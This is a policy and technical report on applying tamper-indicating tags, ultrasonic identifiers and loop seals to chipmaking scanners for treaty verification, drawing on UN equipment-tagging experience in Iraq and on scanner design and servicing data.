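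Another option is to replace one of the tool's bolts with a sealing bolt, as the IAEA does on container lids. Each of the IAEA's ultrasonic sealing bolts contains a random pattern of metal discs and a small part that breaks when someone tries to remove the bolt. An ultrasonic reader checks both and can still identify the bolt after the part has broken. These bolts can last for decades under water. On a scanner, the toolmaker would have to confirm that the replacement bolt held the joint as firmly as the original, because small movements can ruin the alignment of the optics.

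The choice of joint also matters. A seal on an outer cover shows only that nobody has opened that cover. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, point out that a seal on an opening gives no evidence of someone drilling through the side. Inspectors could use eddy currents to check metal panels for cuts, a method that suits equipment the host will not let them modify. But a scanner has many covers, and engineers open some of them for routine work. A seal directly across the joint between lens and frame would stay closed much longer, and nobody could avoid it by entering the scanner another way.

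One electronic seal could protect several joints, since an EOSS fibre can be more than a kilometre long. But if the fibre ran through six joints, an opening at any of them would produce the same record, and inspectors would have to recheck all six. Separate seals would show which joint had opened, and the IAEA can connect up to 32 EOSS seals in a chain and read them through one connection.

A loop seal identifies a scanner only if it ties the rest of the machine to a part that inspectors can recognise. If inspectors thread the loop through two small untagged brackets, the host could unbolt both and fit them to another scanner without opening the loop. If the loop instead passes through the scanner's tagged frame and its lens mount, an intact seal shows that the lens has stayed with that frame since sealing. The seal cannot show that the right lens was there to begin with, so inspectors have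 to identify the lens before they close the loop.

Authorised servicing breaks that link, because an engineer has to cut a passive seal or open an electronic one to remove the lens. A new seal would protect whatever lens the engineer put back, so before closing the loop again, the inspectorate needs evidence that this lens is the original or a replacement the agreement allows.

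## Tagged factory equipment in Iraq, 1994 to 2005

The closest precedent for tagging scanners comes from Iraq. Starting in 1994, UN inspectors attached numbered tags to fermenters, chemical reactors and machine tools that Iraqi factories and laboratories went on using. The tags helped the inspectors keep an inventory while they worked from Baghdad and could visit often, but even then it contained mistakes and omitted equipment that Iraq had hidden. After the inspectors left, the inventory helped them estimate how much equipment had disappeared, but it didn't help them find out where most of that equipment had gone.

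### The monitoring plan

The tagging grew out of the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War. UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry this out and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. In October 1991, Resolution 715 approved long-term plans for checking that Iraq did not rebuild these weapons. Iraq did not accept the plans until November 1993.

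Much of the equipment that worried the inspectors was dual-purpose, with both permitted and banned uses. A fermenter, for example, can grow cultures for vaccines or for anthrax. UNSCOM therefore let Iraq keep many of these machines and tried to track them.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994) describes the procedure. Iraq declared its dual-purpose equipment and updated the declaration every six months. Inspectors then made a baseline inspection of each site, comparing the declaration with what they saw and deciding which machines to monitor. They tagged and listed those machines and wrote a protocol to guide later visits. UNSCOM expected to write about 155 protocols for missile, chemical and biological sites. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), inspectors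 would account for each listed item until Iraq used it up or disposed of it, or it stopped working.

UNSCOM had powers that a chip agreement is unlikely to match. Its inspectors could enter any site without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse (Tucker, 1996, *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*). Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, considered this far more intrusive than any negotiated system could be, because the Security Council had imposed it on the losing side in a war. Staff of the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, similarly warn in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that many of their lessons may not apply elsewhere.

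The inspectors' successes in Iraq may have depended on this access, so the comparison is weakest for those successes. It is stronger for the problems they had with definitions, labels and records despite their powers.

### What the tags were and how inspectors checked them

According to the 1994 report, a team that installed cameras at missile factories in July 1994 also put tags and inventory labels on the equipment there. The report calls the tags "tamper-proof" and says UNSCOM had them specially designed for security, durability and inventory control. It doesn't say what they were made of or how they were attached to the machines. "Tamper-proof" is a strong claim, given that the Los Alamos team later defeated every seal design it examined.

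In May and June 1994 a biological team visited 31 sites in eleven days and found 330 pieces of equipment to monitor. The team described each piece in detail, tagged it and photographed it, and the details went into a database for later inspectors. If a tag fell off, they could still try to recognise the machine from its description and photograph.

Inspectors gave missiles closer attention. In two weeks in June 1994, another team tagged more than 1,300 missiles that Iraq could keep because of their short range. The tags also worked as seals, because the team attached them so that nobody could extend a missile's range without leaving evidence. An earlier team had measured and photographed the main parts of each type of missile, giving inspectors a standard configuration for comparison. A caption in UN Photo's *United Nations Special Commission Undertakes Inspections Aimed at Eliminating Iraq's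 Weapons* (1995) describes an inspector examining the tag on a Silkworm anti-ship missile to check that nobody has removed vital parts or reverse-engineered it.

Up to three times a year, UNSCOM chose as many as a tenth of the missiles and asked Iraq to gather them for inspection. If Iraq had modified ten missiles, three random samples of this size would have had about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If it had modified only one, the chance would have been 27 per cent. Iraq presumably learned which missiles UNSCOM wanted before the inspectors saw them and could have tried to reverse a modification, so the method depended on the tags preserving evidence of it. By April 1995 UNSCOM had carried out three of these inspections and found no modifications.

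The tags on factory machines mainly supported the inventory. Inspectors stationed in Baghdad for about three months at a time visited the sites without notice and checked that the listed machines were still there. UNSCOM also pointed cameras at some key machines, but UNMOVIC found that Iraq often avoided using those machines. The cameras were more helpful when Iraq expected an air strike and moved equipment out of a factory. A tag would then have let inspectors confirm that the same machines came back.

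### Iraq's count and its complaint about notices

*The Ongoing Monitoring System*, Iraq's own account of the inspections, reports that UNSCOM and the IAEA attached 11,105 stickers and seals before the inspectors left in December 1998.

UN figures from the first year of monitoring are much lower. By April 1995 UNSCOM had reported tagging 182 pieces of missile-related equipment and 240 pieces of chemical equipment, of which Iraq destroyed 40 under supervision. Adding the 330 biological items and more than 1,300 missiles gives a little over 2,050 tags, excluding the IAEA's nuclear work. By Iraq's count, the number of monitored sites grew from 110 in 1994 to 595 at the end of 1998. A later list of tagged equipment at one Iraqi site includes biological tag numbers as high as 2498, so if UNSCOM numbered its tags in order, it had attached about 2,500 in biology alone.

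These figures make Iraq's total plausible but cannot confirm it. The total counts stickers and seals, not machines, so replacing a label or adding a second one to the same machine would increase it.

By Iraq's count, the missile, chemical, biological and nuclear groups made 7,855 surprise inspections between August 1994 and December 1998, or about three a year for each of the 595 sites. The rate per site was probably higher in the early years, when there were fewer sites.

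UNSCOM relied on notices from Iraq between visits. In 1994 its biological inspectors drew up a procedure under which Iraq would give 30 days' notice before it moved or modified a listed machine. In its own account, Iraq says it had to give notice even for a move within the same site. It also complains that the inspectors' replies usually came too late, which caused economic losses when sanctions had already damaged the economy. The account gives no examples and no figure for the losses, and Iraq wrote it to show that the inspectors had abused their powers.

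The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the 1994 procedure. UNSCOM had told Iraq that it would handle notices on a no-objection basis, which seems to mean that Iraq could go ahead after 30 days if it had heard nothing. If so, a late reply should not have delayed a move. Perhaps the practice changed as the number of sites grew, or Iraqi managers were afraid to move a machine without written permission. The 30-day wait could also have been a burden in itself, for example when a factory needed to replace a broken machine quickly.

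UNMOVIC accepts part of the wider complaint. Its staff write that inspectors asked for a lot of information that nobody used, and that this burdened both sides unnecessarily.

A chip plant would lose money every day a scanner stood idle while its owner waited for the inspectorate to approve a move. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting the move go ahead if the inspectorate did not answer by a fixed deadline. The deadline would still have to give an inspector time to reach the plant and read the tag before the machine left.

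### Equipment that stayed off the list

Inspectors could tag only the machines they knew about. In January 1994 Iraq declared 35 biological sites, but its forms were incomplete. During visits in April and May, inspectors found dual-purpose equipment that Iraq had failed to declare. The next team concluded that eight undeclared sites also needed monitoring.

These discoveries led to further questions and new declarations. Iraq was allowed to own fermenters, so an untagged one showed that the list was incomplete but did not prove that Iraq was making weapons. An untagged scanner would prove a violation of a fixed limit, but only after the first round of tagging was complete. Until then, a host could say that the inspectors had not reached it yet.

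Iraq hid some equipment for years. UNSCOM's January 1999 report, included in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), describes 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons. Iraq removed them from its main chemical weapons plant before the inspectors arrived in 1991, then moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. Inspectors were tagging chemical equipment during much of that time, but they could not tag these pieces because they had not found them. A crated scanner would be larger and more delicate, but a host might hide it in a similar way if it did not need to use it.

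UNSCOM's policy gave Iraq a reason to hide equipment. Its inspectors generally had dual-purpose machines destroyed if Iraq had bought or used them for banned weapons, even when the same kind of machine was common elsewhere in the country. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq responded by moving equipment, disguising it or denying that it existed. A host that has to scrap its surplus scanners would have the same motive. The host might make a more honest first declaration if the agreement let it put surplus machines into sealed storage.

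UNMOVIC considered the monitoring a success. Its staff write that Iraq stopped several hidden missile projects once monitoring was fully working, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, while the inspectors were away. UNSCOM was more sceptical in 1999. Documents that Iraq handed over in August 1995 had shown that it had seriously misled the inspectors for four years and had continued some banned activity even under monitoring.

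UNMOVIC could look back over a longer period and had interviews in which senior Iraqis described the inspections as a deterrent. But neither assessment separates the effect of the tags from that of the cameras, surveillance flights and surprise visits, so both are weak evidence that the tags themselves deterred Iraq.

In 1996 the Security Council closed part of the gap by setting up a system to monitor imports. The supplier and Iraq both reported each sale of dual-purpose equipment, so inspectors could compare the reports. The inspectors checked the equipment at the border or a customs depot, checked it again after Iraq installed it, and confirmed on later visits that it was still there. UNMOVIC calls the system an enormous benefit and adds that Iraq welcomed it because it allowed some legitimate imports.

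An inspectorate could go further with imported scanners by tagging them when the crates arrive, before the host has had unsupervised access to the machine. The tag would have to go on a part that the engineers would not replace during assembly.

### One site's list

After the 2003 invasion, a US-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq for banned weapons. An annex to its report, the *Summary of Known UN-Tagged Equipment*, compares UN tag records with what the group could find at what appears to be Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. All the tag numbers begin with B, probably for "biological", and most belong to laboratory equipment such as incubators, freeze dryers and fermenters. The list has 56 entries:

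| Status in the list | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Not found | 41 |
| Found, present or in its original place | 11 |
| In a different place | 2 |
| In an underground store, damaged | 2 |

The group therefore identified 15 of the 56 items, or about 27 per cent. The other 41 were listed as "not found", which, according to a note, covers any item that the group could not positively identify. Someone might have removed the label, moved the machine or destroyed it. A freeze dryer without its label could count as not found even if the searchers saw it. For scanners, an inspectorate should record a lost tag and a missing machine separately, and it needs a second way to identify the machine, such as an ultrasonic reading of its frame.

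The group located all seven items that the records placed in or beside Building 53, including several steel fermenters, but identified none of the nine double-jacketed vessels in the biological pesticide building. This suggests that what happened to the building mattered more than the quality of the tag. One site in a country that had just been through a war and widespread looting is a poor guide to how long tags would last in a guarded chip plant.

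The remarks beside the entries are more useful, because many of them describe problems from before the war. One incubator has the remark "tagged in error". Inspectors had recorded it as a shaker incubator, which keeps cultures moving as they grow, but it was an ordinary one. According to another remark, an earlier UNSCOM team had judged a freeze dryer "not taggable", although the dryer has a tag number. The remark gives no reason, but the machine may have had no suitable surface. A third entry has a tag number but also a remark that the machine had no tag.

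For all nine vessels in the pesticide building, the list's only remark is that the tag sheet for the record was still pending. If their labels had come off, the list would have given a searcher almost no other way to identify them.

Some entries also leave it unclear what a tag covered. One tag number covered a fermenter control unit made up of five components. Another covered a set of three 15-litre fermenters, for which the inspectors had noted what look like four serial numbers, one for the control unit and one for each chamber. If a laboratory had replaced one chamber, the tag would have stayed valid even though the set had changed. This problem would be more serious on a scanner, so the record should state which part carries the tag and which other parts the inspectors identified at the same time.

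Two entries are relevant to machines whose factory markings an inspector cannot trust. On one shaker incubator, somebody had written a different model number over the original, but the inspectors could still read the correct one and recorded both. UNSCOM had also tagged a spray dryer built by Tuwaitha's own workshops, and the Iraq Survey Group found it in its original place. The dryer had never been used and is only one case, but it shows that inspectors could add a locally built machine to the inventory without a supplier's serial number.

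Broken machines were another difficulty. UNSCOM planned to track equipment until it no longer worked, but three of the listed machines were out of order and Iraq intended to repair them. One was described as "easily repaired" once spare parts arrived. Keeping them on the list was sensible, because disabled equipment could be restored. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq, under UN supervision, cut a V-shaped piece out of a missile propellant mixing bowl and each of two casting chambers to make them useless. Iraq later welded metal into the gaps and could use them again.

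The rule for a scrapped scanner should therefore require the host to destroy the parts hardest to replace, and the inspector should record their markings first. UNSCOM inspectors did not record markings in September 1991, when they watched Iraq destroy empty bombs. Some of the bombs later turned out to have been intended for biological weapons, and UNSCOM had to ask Iraq for video recordings to work out how many.

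According to UNMOVIC, vague definitions caused some of the confusion over what to declare and monitor. Phrases such as "capable of being modified" led to arguments among the inspectors and with Iraq. In November 2004 a panel of outside experts advised UNMOVIC to define each type of equipment more clearly and take some types off the list. The criteria UNMOVIC proposed were that a machine should be critical, hard to replace and easy for inspectors to recognise.

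A modern scanner meets these criteria well. The difficult cases would be half-assembled machines, old scanners that a plant keeps for spare parts, and laboratory prototypes. An agreement should settle these cases before tagging begins, because inspectors left to decide alone in a plant may reach different answers.

### After the inspectors left

UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived in November 2002 and left in March 2003, shortly before the invasion. In those four months they made 731 inspections at 411 sites. Afterwards UNMOVIC had to follow the equipment by satellite. UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) covers pictures of 378 of the sites. Somebody had emptied or partly emptied 109 of them, where UNMOVIC's records placed about 7,900 pieces of dual-purpose equipment and material. It calculated how much of Iraq's total had gone:

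| Type of equipment | Recorded in Iraq | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermenters, bioreactors and jacketed tanks | 405 | 37 | 9% |
| Shaker incubators | 71 | 7 | 10% |
| Chemical reactor vessels | 98 | 53 | 54% |
| Distillation and absorption columns | 272 | 173 | 63% |
| Machines for making solid missile fuel | 132 | 94 | 71% |
| Machines for making missile hardware | 340 | 289 | 85% |

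The equipment in the last row is the most like a scanner, because it includes computer-controlled milling machines and other precision equipment. Nearly all of the equipment in that row had been in working order. Biological equipment fared better, and UNMOVIC suggests that this was because the sites were smaller and probably had better local security.

UNMOVIC could make these estimates because it had a good inventory. A satellite image can show that a building has collapsed or been cleared, and the inventory shows which machines had stood there. The tags contributed little at this stage, since a satellite cannot read them. UNMOVIC could not tell what had happened to equipment inside undamaged buildings, so the true losses may have been higher.

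The figures therefore cannot be compared directly with the list from Tuwaitha, where the Iraq Survey Group failed to identify 11 of the 20 fermenters and jacketed vessels. UNMOVIC counted only 37 of 405 as removed nationwide. The Survey Group was looking for individual machines on the ground, and its "not found" count included machines that might only have lost their labels.

RFE/RL's *Iraq* (2004) reports that UNMOVIC had traced at least 42 engines from banned missiles to scrapyards outside the country. The article does not specify whether UNMOVIC identified the engines by tags, serial numbers or shape, so it is not evidence that tags survive such a journey. A readable tag could have linked an engine to the site where inspectors last saw it.

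Ewen Buchanan, UNMOVIC's spokesman, told RFE/RL that the agency had tagged thousands of pieces of equipment. "We have a snapshot of what things were like," he said, but it dated from March 2003 and was losing value as people kept dismantling the sites. UNMOVIC suggested that Iraq make a new inventory, which would have recovered some of the information, but the list would again have come from the host country.

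The inspectors had also lost knowledge through staff turnover. UNSCOM borrowed its staff from governments, often for a few weeks or months, and could not always send the same people back to a site. New inspectors spent much of their time learning about particular facilities. Tucker valued people who had served on several inspections, because the evidence at a dual-purpose plant usually lies in small details that only a trained inspector notices. UNMOVIC kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff.

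The written records could not fully make up for this. UNMOVIC admits that some documents went missing or were stolen because neither agency had a good system for filing them. When UNSCOM evacuated Baghdad in October 1998, its staff destroyed computer hard drives that they could not remove. A professional photographer took and labelled the photographs in the early inspections, but later the inspectors took their own, and some were so blurred or poorly labelled that nobody could tell what they showed.

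An inspectorate for scanners would have a far shorter list, so it could afford a trained photographer and keep complete copies of its records in more than one country. If inspectors were away from a chip plant for four years, as they were from Iraq, the host would have time to copy a tag or move it. Even with good records, the inspectors would then have to examine each scanner almost as thoroughly as on the first visit.

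## Tagging an optical scanner

A scanner can change part by part, like the set of fermenters that shared one UN tag at Tuwaitha. Makers build scanners from modules, which engineers repair, upgrade and sometimes move to another machine, so inspectors have to decide which part they are identifying.

The best part of an optical scanner to tag is the projection optics, the lens or set of mirrors that focuses the pattern onto the wafer. These optics are expensive and hard to make, but also hard to reach. A workable scheme would probably need a reflective particle tag on the base frame for routine counts, an ultrasonic reading of the metal that holds the optics, and a loop seal to show whether anyone has removed the optics. These placements are inferred from makers' documents and patents.

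### The main assemblies

In a deep-ultraviolet scanner, a laser in its own cabinet produces the light. The illuminator shapes the beam and directs it through the mask, and the projection lens focuses the mask's image onto the wafer. The mask sits on a moving stage above the lens, and the wafer sits on another below it. Box (2008), a former ASML designer, writes that the mask and wafer move in opposite directions at about a metre per second, with nanometre precision.

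Design News' *A Speedy Machine for Wafer Makers* (2003) explains how ASML's Twinscan keeps vibration away from the lens. A base frame supports the moving parts and the sources of heat. A separate metrology frame holds the lens and the measuring equipment and rests on three actively controlled air mounts. If the metrology frame bends or expands between the lens and a sensor, it causes a measurement error.

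Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV scanner works inside a vacuum vessel and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Its source fires a carbon dioxide laser at droplets of tin, and a large collector mirror gathers the light they give off. The laser is bigger than the scanner, according to an account of a 2019 visit to ASML's factory on the EUV Litho site. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) divides an ASML machine into top, middle, bottom and source modules, with the projection optics in the middle. Slides by Bihr (2022) show that Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics, delivers the illuminator and the projection optics as separate units.

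Other designs arrange the frames differently. The patent document *Lithographic tool with dual isolation system and method for configuring the same* describes a tool with both stages on an isolated base frame and the optics on a bridge above it. An inspector's record should include a drawing or photograph of the tagged part, because "base frame" may refer to a different part on another maker's machine.

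The table rates each assembly as a place for a tag. The figures for light sources come from published service data, and most of the other entries are inferences from the layout.

| Assembly | How often engineers open or replace it | Can a hand-held reader reach it? | Could it be the identity-bearing part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer panels | Often, for routine access | Yes | No |
| Base frame | Rarely | Probably, behind a panel | Only in part, because the optics can leave it |
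| Metrology frame | Rarely | With the machine stopped and open | Only in part, for the same reason |
| Illuminator | Occasionally; engineers can replace its mirrors | The outside of its housing, perhaps | No |
| Projection optics | Rarely, though some designs allow single mirrors to be changed | Lens mount: with the machine open. EUV mirrors: only after venting the vacuum | Yes, the best candidate |
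| Mask stage | For repairs and upgrades | With the machine open | No |
| Wafer stage | For repairs and upgrades | With the machine open | No |
| Light source | Deep ultraviolet: about every 7 to 11 months. EUV: every few weeks or months | Yes, on its cabinet | No |
| Vacuum vessel (EUV) | Main chamber: rarely. Source end: often | The outside, behind a panel | Only in part, like the base frame |

### Panels, frames or optics

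ASML's staff took the side panels off a working EUV scanner to show the EUV Litho visitor the parts inside. If panels come off that easily, a tag on one identifies only the panel. It could help inspectors find the right machine, as the number on a cone beside a missile hatch did, but the host could move the panel to another scanner in minutes. The visit also suggests that an inspector could read a tag on the frame behind a panel while the machine runs, though a chip plant might still insist on stopping the machine for safety or screening off everything except the tag.

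The base frame is a much better place for a tag because it is large and engineers have little reason to replace it. But a tag there stays behind if the optics are removed. Moov's *ASML PAS 5500/300C*, a resale listing for an older ASML machine, offers "Lens unit, Cables & Panels only". A tag on that machine's frame would have stayed with the seller while the lens went to the buyer. A tag on a panel would have gone with the lens, but ended up on a machine with a different frame.

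The metrology frame is closer to the optics, but it has become easier to make. Box explains that ASML used to weld these frames from sheets of invar, an alloy that hardly expands when heated. The frames were very expensive and took about six months to make. ASML then designed a solid aluminium frame that costs much less and takes several weeks. A host with good machining equipment could perhaps make a similar frame, move a tagged scanner's lens into it, and leave a worse lens under the tag.

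The optics are therefore the strongest candidate. In 2003, Design News called the lens the most expensive single component of a Twinscan, at over $1 million in a machine that cost about $10 million. Makers also number their lenses individually. CAE Online's *Used ASML PAS 5500 / 300 #9188016 for sale*, a listing for a machine from 2000, gives a lens number separately from the machine's other details. An inspectorate could therefore ask the supplier of an imported scanner which lens it shipped in which machine, but a host that builds its own lenses would also number them itself.

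An EUV machine projects with several mirrors, so an inspector has no single lens to identify. *Projection Exposure Apparatus for Semiconductor Lithography* (2021), a patent application, describes projection optics made of six mirror modules screwed to a carrying frame. A crane can lift out one module while the others stay in place, and only the replacement may need recalibrating. *Method for Replacing a Mirror in a Projection Exposure Apparatus* (Petri, Runde and colleagues, 2022), a Zeiss patent, describes replacing a projection mirror by measuring the old and new mirrors on the same instrument and adjusting the new one's mounting points to match.

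Patents describe possible designs, and ASML's machines may not use either method. But if a host can replace the mirrors one at a time, a tag on the frame that carries them could stay valid after all six had been replaced. The record would therefore need to identify each mirror module as well as the frame. In the modular design, the back of each module faces away from the mirror and carries the screws and cable connections, so it would be the natural place for a tag or a reading.

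Reaching these parts interrupts the host's production. According to ASML's *Customer support* page, a stopped machine can cost a chipmaker thousands of euros per minute. Even at €1,000 a minute, stopping 200 scanners for an hour each would cost €12 million. Inspectors should therefore read the optics when engineers have already opened the machine, and rely on the base frame the rest of the time.

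### What the cleanroom allows

Several ingredients of the reflective particle tag could cause problems beside a scanner. A tag 5 centimetres square and 1 millimetre thick, made to the historical recipe, would weigh about 6 grams, of which about 4.5 grams would be hematite flakes and the rest resin.

The flakes are the most obvious hazard. Merkle and colleagues measured a mean diameter of 177 micrometres. At that size, the tag would contain roughly 300,000 flakes, each thousands of times wider than the finest features on a chip. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reports that ASML was then approaching one stray particle per 10,000 exposures in the area around the mask, and that some customers wanted even fewer, so spilling a spoonful of flakes would be a serious accident. According to Merkle and colleagues, the powder is also about 90 per cent iron oxide and contains sodium and potassium.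 Chipmakers try to keep iron, sodium and potassium away from wafers because traces can degrade transistors.

Inspectors should therefore never handle dry flakes in the plant. The ready-mixed epoxy pack largely solves that problem, but its hardener may contain amines, as the hardeners in many room-temperature epoxies do. Even a few parts per billion of an amine in the air can spoil the pattern in modern resists (the light-sensitive films on wafers). Light releases an acid in the resist that makes the exposed areas dissolve during processing, and the amine neutralises this acid near the surface. About 4 milligrams of a typical amine would raise its concentration in 1,000 cubic metres of still air by one part per billion. Merkle and colleagues do not give the chemistry of their hardener, so an inspectorate would have to test it before use.

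The historical resin needs no such hardener, but it does need a few minutes of ultraviolet light. A curing lamp can expose resist as a scanner does if the resist absorbs the lamp's wavelength, which is why plants light these areas in yellow. Maas and colleagues quote the speed of ASML's EUV scanners at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. A lamp delivering 100 milliwatts per square centimetre, which is plausible for curing, would give a nearby surface that dose in about a third of a second. The comparison is crude because resists respond differently to each wavelength, but the plant should still remove any coated wafers from the area, and the inspector should cure the tag under an opaque hood. A sealed, lightproof syringe of the historical resin, with the flakes already mixed in, would avoid both loose flakes and amines.

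Either resin may also give off organic vapour. EUV light can break this vapour down on a mirror and leave a carbon film that absorbs some of the light. Merkle and colleagues found that the cured historical resin lost 0.6 per cent of its weight when heated to 325 °C. For the 6-gram tag, that would be about 10 milligrams, enough to coat 5 square metres of mirror with a film 1 nanometre thick. A tag at room temperature would release far less, and most of the vapour would never reach a mirror. However, the resin in a real tag never hardens completely, so it could release more. No resin tag should go inside an EUV machine's vessel without a test under vacuum.

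Preparing the surface also makes dust, because even light abrasion would scrape metal or paint off the scanner. An inspector could abrade the surface under a suction hood, or ask the toolmaker to leave a bare, roughened patch on new machines. Applying the tag in a warehouse or at the toolmaker's factory, before the scanner enters a cleanroom, would be easier still.

The tag's weight is hardly a problem. Box says a metrology frame typically weighs about 1,500 kilograms, so a 6-gram tag would add four parts in a million. Wafer stages are a poor place for the tag. The resin would probably hold at first, even at the accelerations of up to 7 g given on ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics* page, but repeated shaking could crack the tag and shed flakes right beside the wafer.

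Heat is a bigger concern on the metrology frame. Box estimates that the aluminium version can warm by only 0.08 thousandths of a degree in five minutes before its measurements drift by a nanometre. If a curing lamp or a reader put 1 watt into the frame for five minutes, the metal would warm by about 0.22 thousandths of a degree. That would stretch a typical half-metre measuring distance by nearly 3 nanometres, unless the machine's cooling water removed the heat. An inspector should therefore touch this frame or shine a lamp on it only while the scanner is stopped, and the host should be able to let the frame's temperature settle before printing again.

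### Three devices in three places

The reflective particle tag is the best choice for the base frame. The frame already carries motors and heat sources, so a reader that docks onto it should do no harm. The inspector should choose a cool spot, because Merkle and colleagues report that the resin starts to soften at about 50 °C, and a genuine tag could fail inspection if the resin softened enough for the flakes to shift. An ultrasonic reading of the metal beside the tag would make a good backup. A loop seal would add little, since it needs another part to connect to.

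Ultrasound looks better on the metrology frame and the lens mount because it adds nothing permanent near the optics. The solid aluminium frame is particularly suitable because aluminium gave stable readings in Good and colleagues' tests, and a transplanted piece would be harder to hide in a thick block than in a frame of welded sheets. But the operator has to press the reader against a structure that normally floats on air mounts, so engineers would first have to bring the structure to rest. A resin tag with a hand-held reader would avoid this pressure, but the resin would stay near the lens for years.

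The loop seal belongs at the joint between the lens and the metrology frame. The inspector could thread an optical fibre through both parts and put the body of an electronic seal outside the machine, where it adds no heat near the optics. Running the same fibre on to the tagged base frame would tie all three parts together, but a tight fibre between the two frames could carry vibration past the air mounts. A few centimetres of slack would reduce the vibration and still be too little to let anyone lift out the metre-long lens.

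On an EUV machine, the best place for the seal is probably the outside of the vacuum vessel, across the covers that give access to the optics. A host that cut through the wall to avoid the seal would have to weld the hole shut, because a vacuum vessel must not leak. An inspector could look for the weld, but could not tell from the seal which mirrors had changed.

When the vessel is open, the toolmaker's own equipment might help inspectors identify the mirrors. *Method for Maintaining a Projection Exposure Apparatus* (2023), another patent application, proposes removing one mirror module and screwing a robot arm into its place. The arm finds its position from a mark on the carrying frame and can carry an optical microscope or instruments for detecting cracks in the metal. The application gives an accuracy of 20 micrometres for one type of mark, which is much finer than an ultrasonic reading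 needs, so such an arm could easily return to the same spot on a frame.

A microscope would suit the inside of the vessel better than an ultrasonic probe, because it needs no gel. Inspectors would have to bring or authenticate the microscope themselves, since a host that controls the arm could show them a recorded image. They should not treat the positioning marks as tags, because each mark in the design described is a plate held by four screws, and anyone could move it to another frame.

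### What servicing would disturb

Where a tag is placed determines which kinds of servicing it survives. The entries below assume a tag on the base frame, an ultrasonic reading spot on the lens mount (or on the EUV carrying frame), and a loop seal that guards the optics.

| Service event | Tag on base frame | Ultrasonic spot | Loop seal on optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-source maintenance | Undisturbed | Undisturbed | Undisturbed if the source has a separate cover |
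| Stage exchange | Undisturbed if clear of the stage's path | Undisturbed on a lens mount | Probably undisturbed on a lens; opened if the stage shares a sealed vessel |
| Optics replacement | Undisturbed, so it gives no sign of the change | Leaves with the lens; stays if only EUV mirrors change | Opened |
| Field upgrade | Usually undisturbed | Depends on the parts replaced | Opened if the upgrade reaches the optics |
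| Refurbishment | May suffer from cleaning or repainting | Should still match if the metal is unchanged | Opened |
| Relocation | Should survive, but needs protection in transit | Should survive with its part | Opened if the optics travel separately |

Light sources need the most frequent attention. Cymer (2017), which makes lasers for deep-ultraviolet scanners, said its earlier lasers needed service every 30 billion pulses, or every seven to eight months in a busy plant. It extended this to 40 billion pulses, or nine to eleven months at the same pace. Even the main parts of these lasers wear out. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* gives a lifetime of up to 70 billion pulses for the chamber that produces the light, or about a year and a half at Cymer's pace. An inspector who tagged the chamber would therefore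 be tagging a part that is routinely replaced.

EUV sources need attention more often. SemiWiki identified the tin droplet generator as the largest cause of downtime. It lasted about 1,000 hours (six weeks of continuous use) at the end of 2018, and ASML expected 1,500 hours (nine weeks) by late 2019. The collector mirror also gets dirty. *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Chen's forum summary of an ASML talk, reports that the mirror lost 10 per cent of its performance after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of continuous firing. Current machines may do better, but these figures rule out a passive seal on the source, because an inspector would have to replace it several times a year.

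The machine's design affects how much of it engineers disturb during this work. The EUV Litho visitor learned that engineers had to largely dismantle older scanners to change the collector, while the NXE:3400C had doors for the purpose. According to WikiChip Fuse, the change once took up to a week but took a little over a day by 2019. ASML slides from that year gave a time of less than eight hours for the NXE:3400C. A seal on the optics could stay closed during source maintenance on a machine with those doors, but the same job might require opening it every time on an older machine.

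Stages and optics have no comparable published schedule, so the electronic seal's record would be especially useful for them. Inspectors could use the first year's openings to learn how often such work happens and whether one plant opens its machines much more often than another.

Frequent servicing also gives inspectors chances to look inside. WikiChip Fuse reports that deep-ultraviolet scanners were available for production more than 95 per cent of the time in 2019, which leaves up to 18 days of downtime a year. The newest EUV machines are down more often. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports 84 per cent availability for July 2026, equivalent to 58 days of downtime a year, and a target of 90 per cent for the last quarter. Many stops are unplanned or do not expose the optics, so an inspector would have to be based nearby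 to use them.

Field upgrades may raise a scanner's output while leaving its tag intact, which would undermine the purpose of counting scanners. ASML's income from service and upgrades rose by 26.2 per cent in 2025, which its *2025 Annual Report* attributes partly to more upgrades of EUV machines at customers' plants. The product plans that Maas and colleagues presented include an upgrade that would raise one high-end model's output from 150 to 190 wafers an hour. An inspectorate that used a correct count of scanners to estimate a plant's maximum output would then underestimate it by about a fifth. The record for each tag should therefore include the machine's model and its installed upgrades.

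Refurbishment is rarer but far more thorough. According to ASML's *Refurbished systems* page, the company takes its older PAS machines apart into modules, cleans and repairs them, and puts them back together. Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, writes that ASML refurbishes about 30 machines in a typical year and had more than 5,000 in use at the end of 2022, so the average machine has less than a 1 per cent chance of being refurbished in any year. The risk is concentrated in older models. ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500* reports well over 500 refurbished machines in that series alone. ASML (2026) reports that the company also sold 38 used lithography machines in 2024 and 27 in 2025.

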